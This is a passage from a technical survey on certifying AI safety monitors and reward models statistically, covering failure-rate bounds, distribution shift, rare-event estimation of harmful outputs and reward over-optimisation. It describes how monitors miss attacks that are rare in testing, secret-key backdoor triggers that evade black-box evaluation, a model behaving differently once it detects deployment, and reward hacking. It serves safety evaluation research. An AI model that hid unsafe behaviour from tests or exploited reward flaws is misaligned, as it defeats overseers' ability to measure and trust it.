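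The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the probability that a particular monitor is good. If a company tests 20 monitors whose miss rates are all slightly above 0.1%, it should expect about one of them to pass.

When some tests fail, evaluators can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method that includes every failure rate under which the observed number of failures would not be surprising. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval and raises the zero-failure bound to about $3.7/n$. The table uses the one-sided version.

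| Misses observed | 95% bound on the miss rate after 3,000 tests | Tests needed to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 0.57% | 17.0 million |

The same method works for a reward model if the evaluator first decides what counts as a failure. Suppose a failure is an error above 0.1, and 3,000 random inputs produce none. Then, with 95% confidence, the error exceeds 0.1 on at most 0.1% of inputs, though the test doesn't limit how large the error can be on those inputs.

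The tests must be independent. If the 3,000 transcripts are variations on 30 attacks, and the monitor treats all variations of an attack alike, the evaluator has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. Independence also fails if developers repair the monitor after a miss and rerun it on the same transcripts, because they have fitted the monitor to those transcripts.

Attack transcripts can also be hard to collect. If one ordinary transcript in a thousand contains misbehaviour, an evaluator must label about 3 million transcripts to find 3,000 attacks. Evaluators can avoid this labelling by writing attacks themselves, but then the certificate covers only attacks like theirs.

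### Very small failure rates

A miss rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 misses in a million attempts. Certifying a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a miss, and each further tenfold reduction in that rate takes ten times as many tests.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of software in aircraft and other critical systems. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

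Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb that after a period without failures, the chance that another period of the same length will also be free of failures is about even. The same is true of the monitor if, before testing, every miss rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the next $n$ will also be clean is then $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, just over one half.

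Choosing the tests cleverly does not help much in general. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) considers components that small Boolean circuits can compute, whose inputs are strings of bits. It compares a flawless component with one that fails only on a single, randomly placed run of consecutive strings. Both belong to the class, because a small circuit can check whether a string lies in a given run. If the run takes up $1/(4T)$ of all strings, an evaluator with $T$ queries has at most a 25% chance of hitting it. With 3,000 queries, an evaluator therefore cannot reliably tell a flawless component from one that fails on one string in 12,000. This holds even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier results, and even if it makes more queries than the number of bits needed to describe the circuit.

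Some classes of functions are much easier to test. A parity function reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of a binary string is odd or even, and two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. Wu and colleagues point out that if the component and the correct rule are both parity functions, a few random tests will expose any error. The probability that twenty tests all miss it is about one in a million.

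### When deployment differs from the tests

The zero-failure bound applies to the distribution the test inputs were drawn from. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies what happens when inputs that are rare in testing become common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to a driver in a snowy region.

Suppose one monitor catches every attack, and another catches every attack except those written in Welsh. One test transcript in 10,000 is in Welsh, but after release, attackers write 20% of their attacks in Welsh. With 3,000 random tests, there is a 74% chance that none is in Welsh. In that case the two monitors produce identical results, so the evaluator must give the same estimate for both, even though the second misses 20% of attacks after release.

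In Srivastava's notation, a trigger is an input on which the two models differ. Triggers have probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in deployment, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The two models' deployment risks therefore differ by at least $\delta L$. If none of the $m$ tests is a trigger, which happens with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the evaluator's errors for the two models add up to at least $\delta L$. The average of the two is then at least $\delta L/2$. Srivastava takes a slightly longer route, through a yes-or-no decision between the models, and proves that any estimate has an expected error of at least

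$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for one of the two. In the example, $\delta=0.2$, $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $m=3{,}000$, so no method can guarantee an expected error below 3.7 percentage points. The direct argument doubles this to 7.4.

The certificate remains correct for the test distribution, because the unsafe monitor misses only 0.01% of attacks like those in the tests, below the certified bound of 0.1%.

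Running more tests makes the evaluator more likely to find the flaw. For a trigger that appears in one test in 1,000, Srivastava calculates that 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of encountering it, which is the zero-failure calculation in reverse. For the Welsh attacks, the same chance requires about 30,000 tests. Finding the flaw shows the evaluator only that it exists, because the tests don't measure how often attackers will write in Welsh.

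Limiting how far the test and deployment distributions can differ would restore a guarantee. If deployment makes no input more than 10 times as likely as testing did, the deployment miss rate is at most 10 times the test miss rate, so 3,000 clean tests bound it by 1%. If instead the probability of every set of inputs differs by at most 0.05 between testing and deployment, the miss rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points, to about 5.1%. In the Welsh example, attacks in that language became 2,000 times as common, so the first bound exceeds 100%. Either limit is an assumption about future use, and it is hardest to justify when attackers choose their inputs after studying the monitor. A model that can distinguish tests from deployment could create the same problem without an attacker, since being in deployment would be the trigger.

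A red-teamer does not have to sample from the test distribution and might think of trying Welsh. For evaluators who choose each query after seeing earlier answers, Srivastava places the triggers at random, so that every query has probability $\varepsilon$ of finding one. The lower bound on the expected error is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same numbers, this is less than 0.002 percentage points. The bound is so much weaker because triggers placed at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. The proof also needs the queried inputs to make up a negligible share of deployment, a condition Srivastava does not state. For example, if everyone used the model on one known input, a single query would reveal the model's risk.

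A large deployment risk can stay hidden from a red-teamer only if someone else can find the triggers that the red-teamer cannot. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person with a secret key could trigger unsafe behaviour on every deployment input, while no efficient evaluator limited to queries could tell the model from a safe one.

Access to the model's internals may help. Srivastava considers a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the current input is a trigger. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggers it recognises, $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs it correctly passes, and $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for guessing. Srivastava states that

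$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment, and as many from testing, are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, except with probability $\eta$. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 62,000 of each. The count doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing.

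However, the formula's correction for the probe's mistakes is faulty because it combines the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs without weighting them by the number of inputs in each group. Suppose triggers make up 10% of both samples, and the model always fails on triggers and never on anything else. The true risk is 10%, but with the 90% probe, Srivastava's estimate approaches 1.2% as the evaluator collects more samples. An evaluator who can label deployment inputs doesn't need the probe, because averaging about 740 labels gives the promised accuracy. A probe could be useful when the evaluator has deployment inputs but no labels for them.

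### Tests across many environments

A developer who doesn't know what deployment will look like can list several possible environments, such as different languages or professions, and certify the failure rate in each. Wu and colleagues prove that this can require on the order of $k/t^2$ tests for $k$ environments, where $t$ is the permitted error in each failure rate. Estimating only the worst of the $k$ rates can require the same order of tests.

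In the proof, each environment consists of a single input, and the model answers at random. A coin toss decides whether its failure rate on that input is $\tfrac12+2t$ or $\tfrac12-2t$. It takes on the order of $1/t^2$ tests to tell which, and tests in one environment give no information about the others. Measuring one failure rate to within 0.05 takes 740 labels, but measuring 100 rates so that all are that accurate at once takes about 1,660 labels per environment, or 166,000 in total.

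If the environments overlap, the same tests can serve several of them. The evaluator draws inputs from one shared distribution $q$ and, for environment $i$, multiplies each result by $p_i(x)/q(x)$, the ratio of the input's probability in that environment to its probability under $q$. Inputs that are more common in the environment than in the shared sample therefore count for more. To measure the overlap, Wu and colleagues use

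$$V=\min_q\ \max_i\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_i(x)}{q(x)}-1\Big)^2\Big],$$

which is zero when all the environments are identical. They prove that a number of tests of order

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(k/\eta)}{t^2}$$

is enough to estimate every rate to within $t$, except with probability $\eta$.

Suppose 100 environments each draw uniformly from a different half of the same pool of prompts. If the evaluator samples uniformly from the whole pool, every weight is either 0 or 2, and $V$ is at most 1. About 6,600 tests are then enough to estimate all 100 failure rates to within 0.05, which is 1/25 of the number needed for unrelated environments.

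The method can also cover infinitely many environments. For strings of $\ell$ bits in which each bit is independently 1 with the same unknown probability, Wu and colleagues bound the number of tests by a constant times $\sqrt{\ell}\,\ln(\ell/(t\eta))/t^2$, simultaneously for every value of that probability. In all these cases, the evaluator must know each environment's distribution well enough to calculate the weights. This is possible when a computer program generates the inputs, but rarely when people type them.

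### Valid bounds for language models

Language models add another source of chance because they usually sample their responses at random. A model can refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply the next time, and a monitor that is itself a language model can flag a transcript on one run and miss it on another. The methods below estimate how often language models produce harmful or other unwanted outputs, and two of them give bounds that are mathematically valid under their stated conditions.

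*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying distributions of prompts. An evaluator might define a graph of related questions and have the program turn random paths through it into conversations. The program draws independent prompts, checks the model's responses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL had at least a 90% chance of giving incorrect and unsafe responses in driving scenes with right turns in the rain. In another, with 95% confidence, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

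Because the program generates the prompts, the evaluator can ensure that they are independent and come from exactly the stated distribution. The interval does not show whether real driving or real attacks resemble that distribution. The two findings are also lower bounds on failure, and they are strong evidence against using these models in such settings even if the rest of deployment looks different.

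Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. All possible responses therefore form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. They search the tree for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. Since the search may miss some, the sum is a lower bound on the true probability. The bound holds with certainty because the method calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from random draws.

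They choose where to search using directions in the model's internal state that they associate with harmful responses. A poor choice of direction makes the bound less useful but doesn't invalidate it.

In an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the search used 1,000 generated tokens and produced a lower bound of about $4\times10^{-7}$ on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response, and its 95% interval ran from 0 to about 5%. For Phi-4 and a different prompt, 1,000 tokens yielded only about a dozen complete responses, and the upper limit was 26%. The search can refute a claim that harmful responses to the first prompt are rarer than one in 10 million. Certifying that they are rare requires an upper bound, for which Nazeri and colleagues still rely on the Clopper–Pearson interval. That interval needs millions of samples with no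 harmful response to certify a rate of one in a million.

All of these bounds depend on the checker that classifies responses as harmful. In several of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the checker only searched for words on a list, so the bound is on the probability that a response contains a listed word.

### Estimates from fewer samples

Other methods need fewer samples because they extrapolate, or sample more heavily where failures seem likely. They estimate the failure probability without guaranteeing a limit on the error.

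Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to larger sets of prompts. They measure the probability $P$ that the model's response to each test prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the largest $P$ grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that under certain conditions $-\ln P$ for the worst prompt falls as a power of the number of prompts. For example, suppose it is 16 for the worst of 100 prompts and 8 for the worst of 1,000. If the pattern holds, it will be 4 for the worst of 10,000 and 2 for the worst of 100,000. The worst prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour would rise from about one in 9 million to 14%.

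In practice, the forecast comes from a line fitted to the ten highest scores, so a few unusual test prompts can change it. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings for the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50.

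Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but can miss other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether some prompt would succeed more often than not. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and note that adversaries may adapt. Their forecasts therefore address the difference in scale between testing and deployment, but would not detect the Welsh attacks.

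In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use fewer samples to estimate the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful response. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal state, then sample responses from that version. To correct for the change, they use importance sampling, which weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version produces 50 harmful responses in 500 samples, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is $50\times0.001/500$, or one in 10,000.

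They tested five models on 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 ordinary samples per request as a reference. Importance sampling estimates generally agreed with the reference using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Checking a single response per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request.

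The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful response, each with probability one in 10,000, and the unsafe version often gives the first kind but gives the second only once in a million samples. A run of 500 samples will almost always miss the second kind, so the estimate will be half the true risk, and an evaluator with only that run has no warning that anything is missing. About once in 2,000 runs, a response of the second kind appears with a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate above 20%. The reweighting across environments avoided this problem because the evaluator knew the distributions and could limit the weights in advance.

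The method also needs the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and its result applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings generally kept the harmful meaning and used no tricks to get past the model's refusals, but they could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to $1.5\times10^{-3}$. They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. However, they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests and the predictions were not tested on new subjects.

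In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for an unsafe version of the model. They generate many responses from the original model in parallel and pause at intervals. At each pause, they group similar unfinished responses, make extra copies in groups with few members and discard some from crowded groups. The responses in a group share its weight, so the group's total stays the same. If a group with a weight of 0.001 ends up with ten copies of one response, each carries 0.0001. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the unwanted behaviour. It is unbiased for any grouping, but a useful grouping must separate beginnings that are likely to lead to that behaviour from the rest.

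In the main example, a small model wrote children's stories and the rare event was a toxic one. About a million ordinary samples included 13 toxic stories, giving a reference probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the method averaged $1.29\times10^{-5}$ over 40 runs. The standard deviation between runs was $2.0\times10^{-5}$, larger than the probability itself. Ordinary sampling would need about twice as many samples for the same precision. With random groups, the method was more than five times worse than ordinary sampling.

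In the same example, Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of $3.7\times10^{-5}$, higher than the $2.9\times10^{-5}$ expected from ordinary sampling. Its savings seem to depend on the model and the behaviour. Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In an experiment with another story prompt, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxicity and reused the old samples. The importance-sampling estimate was then 58% too low, while the weighted ensembles' errors ranged from about 1% to 14%.

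Anyone comparing such methods must decide which errors matter most. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They tested several methods on models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. These probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

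The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, so that a probability of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, an older method did best because it tends to overestimate. Methods that search directly for inputs that produce the rarest tokens often found none and returned zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety.

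Parulekar and Liu could score these estimates because earlier researchers had run the small models on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain.

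## Theorems and experiments on optimising a learned reward

Statistical tests bound how often a reward model is wrong on inputs like those tested, but training a language model on the reward model's scores changes the inputs. The trained model writes more high-scoring responses, including some that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The reward model's mean error can therefore be much higher on the trained model's responses than it was in tests before training.

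Papers on this subject call a model's rule for choosing responses its policy, and they call the reference judgement $f$ the true reward. A policy's loss is how much less true reward it gets than the best available policy.

### Why a worst-case error of ε costs at most 2ε

Take a single prompt. Let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest score $g$ and $y^*$ the response with the highest true reward $f$. Since $h = g - f$,

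$$f(y^*) - f(\hat y) \;=\; \big[g(y^*) - g(\hat y)\big] + \big[h(\hat y) - h(y^*)\big] \;\le\; h(\hat y) - h(y^*).$$

The first bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat y$ has the highest score. If the worst-case error is at most $\varepsilon$, then $h(\hat y)\le\varepsilon$ and $h(y^*)\ge-\varepsilon$, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. Averaging over prompts and responses preserves the inequality, so the bound also covers policies that choose at random.

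The factor of 2 is necessary. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a reward model may give a score of 0.5 both to the best response, whose true reward is 0.6, and to a response whose true reward is 0.4. A policy that picks the worse response loses 0.2, or $2\varepsilon$.

A uniform guarantee is therefore enough to make optimisation safe, however hard the optimiser searches. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) similarly bounds the loss by the largest estimation error over the possible actions. For many classes of functions, though, a uniform guarantee takes exponentially many labels. The inequality also shows that it is more than the developer needs, since only the difference between the errors at $\hat y$ and $y^*$ matters. But nobody knows before training which two responses those will be.

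### A small mean error with a loss near 1

Suppose a language model can give response A, with a true reward of 0.99, or response B, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores A correctly but gives B a score of 1. If B makes up one in 10,000 responses in the test data, the mean error is 0.0001. A policy that maximises the score always chooses B and loses 0.99 in true reward. An evaluator who labels 1,000 random responses has a 90% chance of never seeing B.

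A low enough mean error would rule this out. Let $q$ be the probability of the rarest response in the data and $\eta$ the mean error. The errors at $\hat y$ and $y^*$ contribute at least $q\,(|h(\hat y)|+|h(y^*)|)$ to $\eta$, so the loss is at most $\eta/q$. With $q = 0.0001$, a mean error of 0.00001 would limit the loss to 0.1.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove results of this kind for general decision problems, in which an action can also affect later situations. Their positive theorem says that a sufficiently low mean error guarantees a low loss if every action in every situation has a nonzero probability of appearing in the data. For language models, the required error is unattainably low. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so $q$ is at most $10^{-470}$, and the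 mean error would have to be even smaller.

Their negative theorem shows that for any fixed mean error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with a large loss. In the one-prompt setting, if the permitted mean error is 0.01 and some worthless response has a probability below 0.01 in the data, the reward model can overrate that response by 1 without exceeding that limit. Spreading the data more evenly does not help when there are many bad responses. Among 101 of them, at least one has a probability below 0.01, because the probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

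The negative theorem shows that a reward model with a good test result could mislead the optimiser. It does not establish how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Developers usually discourage the trained policy $\pi$ from moving far from the original model $\pi_0$. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

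$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

Training then maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty solves the problem in the example, because B's lead of 0.01 in the score raises its probability only from 0.0001 to 0.00011. But if the reward model had given B a score of 2.37, the trained policy would choose B 99% of the time, and the mean error would still be only 0.00024. The lead a response needs for the trained policy to favour it grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the weight of its error in the mean shrinks in proportion to its rarity. For any fixed $\beta$, a rare enough response can therefore cause an almost total loss even when the mean error is tiny. Fluri and colleagues prove that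 regularised training has the same weakness in general. Restricting the scores to the range from 0 to 1 would help, because training could then multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original model's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy could score a million on one response in 100,000 and otherwise behave like the original. Its average score would rise by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If those scores are errors, the true reward is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small divergence.

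They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results are only mildly reassuring, because the experiment measured the tail of the scores and the theorem concerns the errors. Kwa and colleagues also concede that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

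### When optimisation can shift probabilities only so far

A developer who limits the optimisation does not need a uniform guarantee. If the optimised policy makes no response more than $C$ times as likely as it was in the test data, the mean error grows by at most a factor of $C$. This is the same bound given earlier for a monitor whose inputs shift after testing. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a bounded ratio of this kind as a coverage condition, which requires the data to give enough probability to whatever the new policy will do.

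Best-of-$n$ sampling automatically satisfies this condition. The developer draws $n$ responses from the original model and releases the one with the highest score. A response can be released only if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in a single draw. So $C$ is at most $n$. If the mean error on the original model's responses is 0.01 and $n = 16$, the mean error on the released responses is at most 0.16.

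The developer can compute the average score of the released responses without any labels. If that average is 0.90, the true reward of those responses averages at least $0.90-0.16=0.74$. The average loss compared with always releasing the truly best of the 16 draws is also at most 0.16. This is because the loss on each set of draws is at most $|h(\hat y)|+|h(y^*)|$, which cannot exceed the sum of all 16 errors, and that sum averages $16\times0.01=0.16$.

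This bound is nearly tight in bad cases. If 1% of responses are worthless but outscore everything else, best-of-16 returns one of them 15% of the time, and best-of-300 does so 95% of the time. An evaluator who knows the root-mean-square error can sometimes prove a tighter bound, because best-of-$n$ increases that error by at most a factor of $\sqrt n$. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the mean error of best-of-16 is at most 0.04. All these figures assume that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts.

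Reinforcement learning can make $C$ much larger. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best KL-penalised policy can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, times as likely. Long sequences of decisions cause a similar problem, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon. A policy that changes the probability of each step by a factor of at most 1.1 can change the probability of a 100-step sequence by a factor of about 13,800.

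### Drawing more samples, and being pessimistic

The bound for best-of-$n$ gets worse as $n$ grows, yet developers want a large $n$ because more draws are more likely to include an excellent response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. It compares each method with a target policy $\pi^*$ and measures coverage by the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the target's own responses. If the target always gives one excellent response that the original model gives 1% of the time, this average is 100.

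Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's responses, and $C^*$ for the coverage number. Huang and colleagues prove that no method working from the reward model's scores can guarantee a loss below

$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$$

when $C^*$ is at least 16. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 0.025 when $C^*$ is 100, and 0.1 when it is 1,600. The rarer the good responses are, the more a given error costs.

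For best-of-$n$, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the loss has two parts. One falls roughly like $C^*/n$, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, because they also include more overrated responses. The same paper constructs cases in which the loss does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Even with the ideal $n$, best-of-$n$ can leave a loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible order is $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants and coverage, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

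Their alternative gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{g(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to make the weights average 1. The weight rises in proportion to the score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, compared with 22,026 times under the KL penalty. This method reaches the best possible order of loss, and once $n$ is large enough, further draws cannot push it below its guarantee. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C^*$, however, and a developer may know neither.

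The general principle is pessimism, which means preferring responses whose scores the data support well. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a case with only four actions in which maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size. A pessimistic method's loss in the same case shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. A pessimistic method also needs data that cover only a single good policy, whereas a greedy optimiser needs data that cover every policy it might try, since any badly covered one could look best by mistake.

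### How much information about the true reward is enough

Three theoretical papers from 2026 ask what a limited amount of information about the true reward can support. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a proxy for the true reward. They call the result catastrophic if the true reward falls below a threshold $V$. Let $v$ be the average true reward, plus half its standard deviation, that the agent would get by maximising an unrelated reward. Let $p$ be the chance that a capable agent aiming for one particular outcome could bring it about, taking the most attainable outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

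$$\frac1p\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. The factor $1/p$ appears because most outcomes are out of reach, so the proxy must describe enough safe ones for the agent to find one that it can attain.

With $V = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the answer is 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses gives at most one bit, so a developer with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Collecting that many is expensive but possible, and a pretrained language model already contains a lot of information about what people want.

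Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket in the formula to reach a terabyte with $V = 0.5$, $v$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The outcomes that unrelated goals lead to would need to have almost exactly zero value, rather than just little value.

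The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a similar one. In a second version, the designer knows in advance which outcomes share the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. In information-based complexity, this is a model class with no smoothness, where a sample gives no information about any other point (or any other group). The designer must also fix the proxy before the agent acts, which rules out later corrections. A more encouraging third theorem shows that, for any positive number of bits, there is some proxy that does better under weak enough optimisation than a policy chosen without information, provided such policies differ in value.

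Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make a similar independence assumption and obtain a milder conclusion. In their model, each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If every response is a possible answer to every prompt, then $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can raise the average true reward by at most

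$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2M)\}} .$$

The term with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the rest. A policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. The highest of $m$ independent normal values is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $m = 2M$, the limit is 5.2 standard deviations for 300,000 comparisons and 5.6 for 3 million. The formula also suggests letting $K$ grow like $\ln M$, since the data cannot help the policy benefit from a larger divergence.

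In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers rare states with high losses and concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The supporting theorem is narrower. It concerns agents, human or artificial, that try to agree on the expected value of a task by sampling from one another's beliefs. For one class of sampling protocols, there are two agents whose beliefs differ by an amount $\nu$ and who need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before their first message. If $\nu$ is one in a million, they need roughly a million samples, much as in the zero-failure calculation. Nayebi obtains a sample requirement exponential in the number of states by constructing beliefs for which $\nu$ is exponentially small in that number.

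The theorem does not involve a policy that maximises a learned reward, so the claim that reward hacking is inevitable is Nayebi's interpretation. The theorem more directly supports the practical advice that evaluators should deliberately sample the states where errors would do most harm, since uniform sampling will rarely reach them.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward and called it the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons it had labelled, then optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell.

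With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that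 this might depend on their settings.

Methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting the training objective for response length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

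Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and tested them on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. A fit in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy hardly distinguish it from the predicted $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which fitted better for the larger proxies. Under either fit, a tenfold increase in comparisons raises peak gold reward only modestly.

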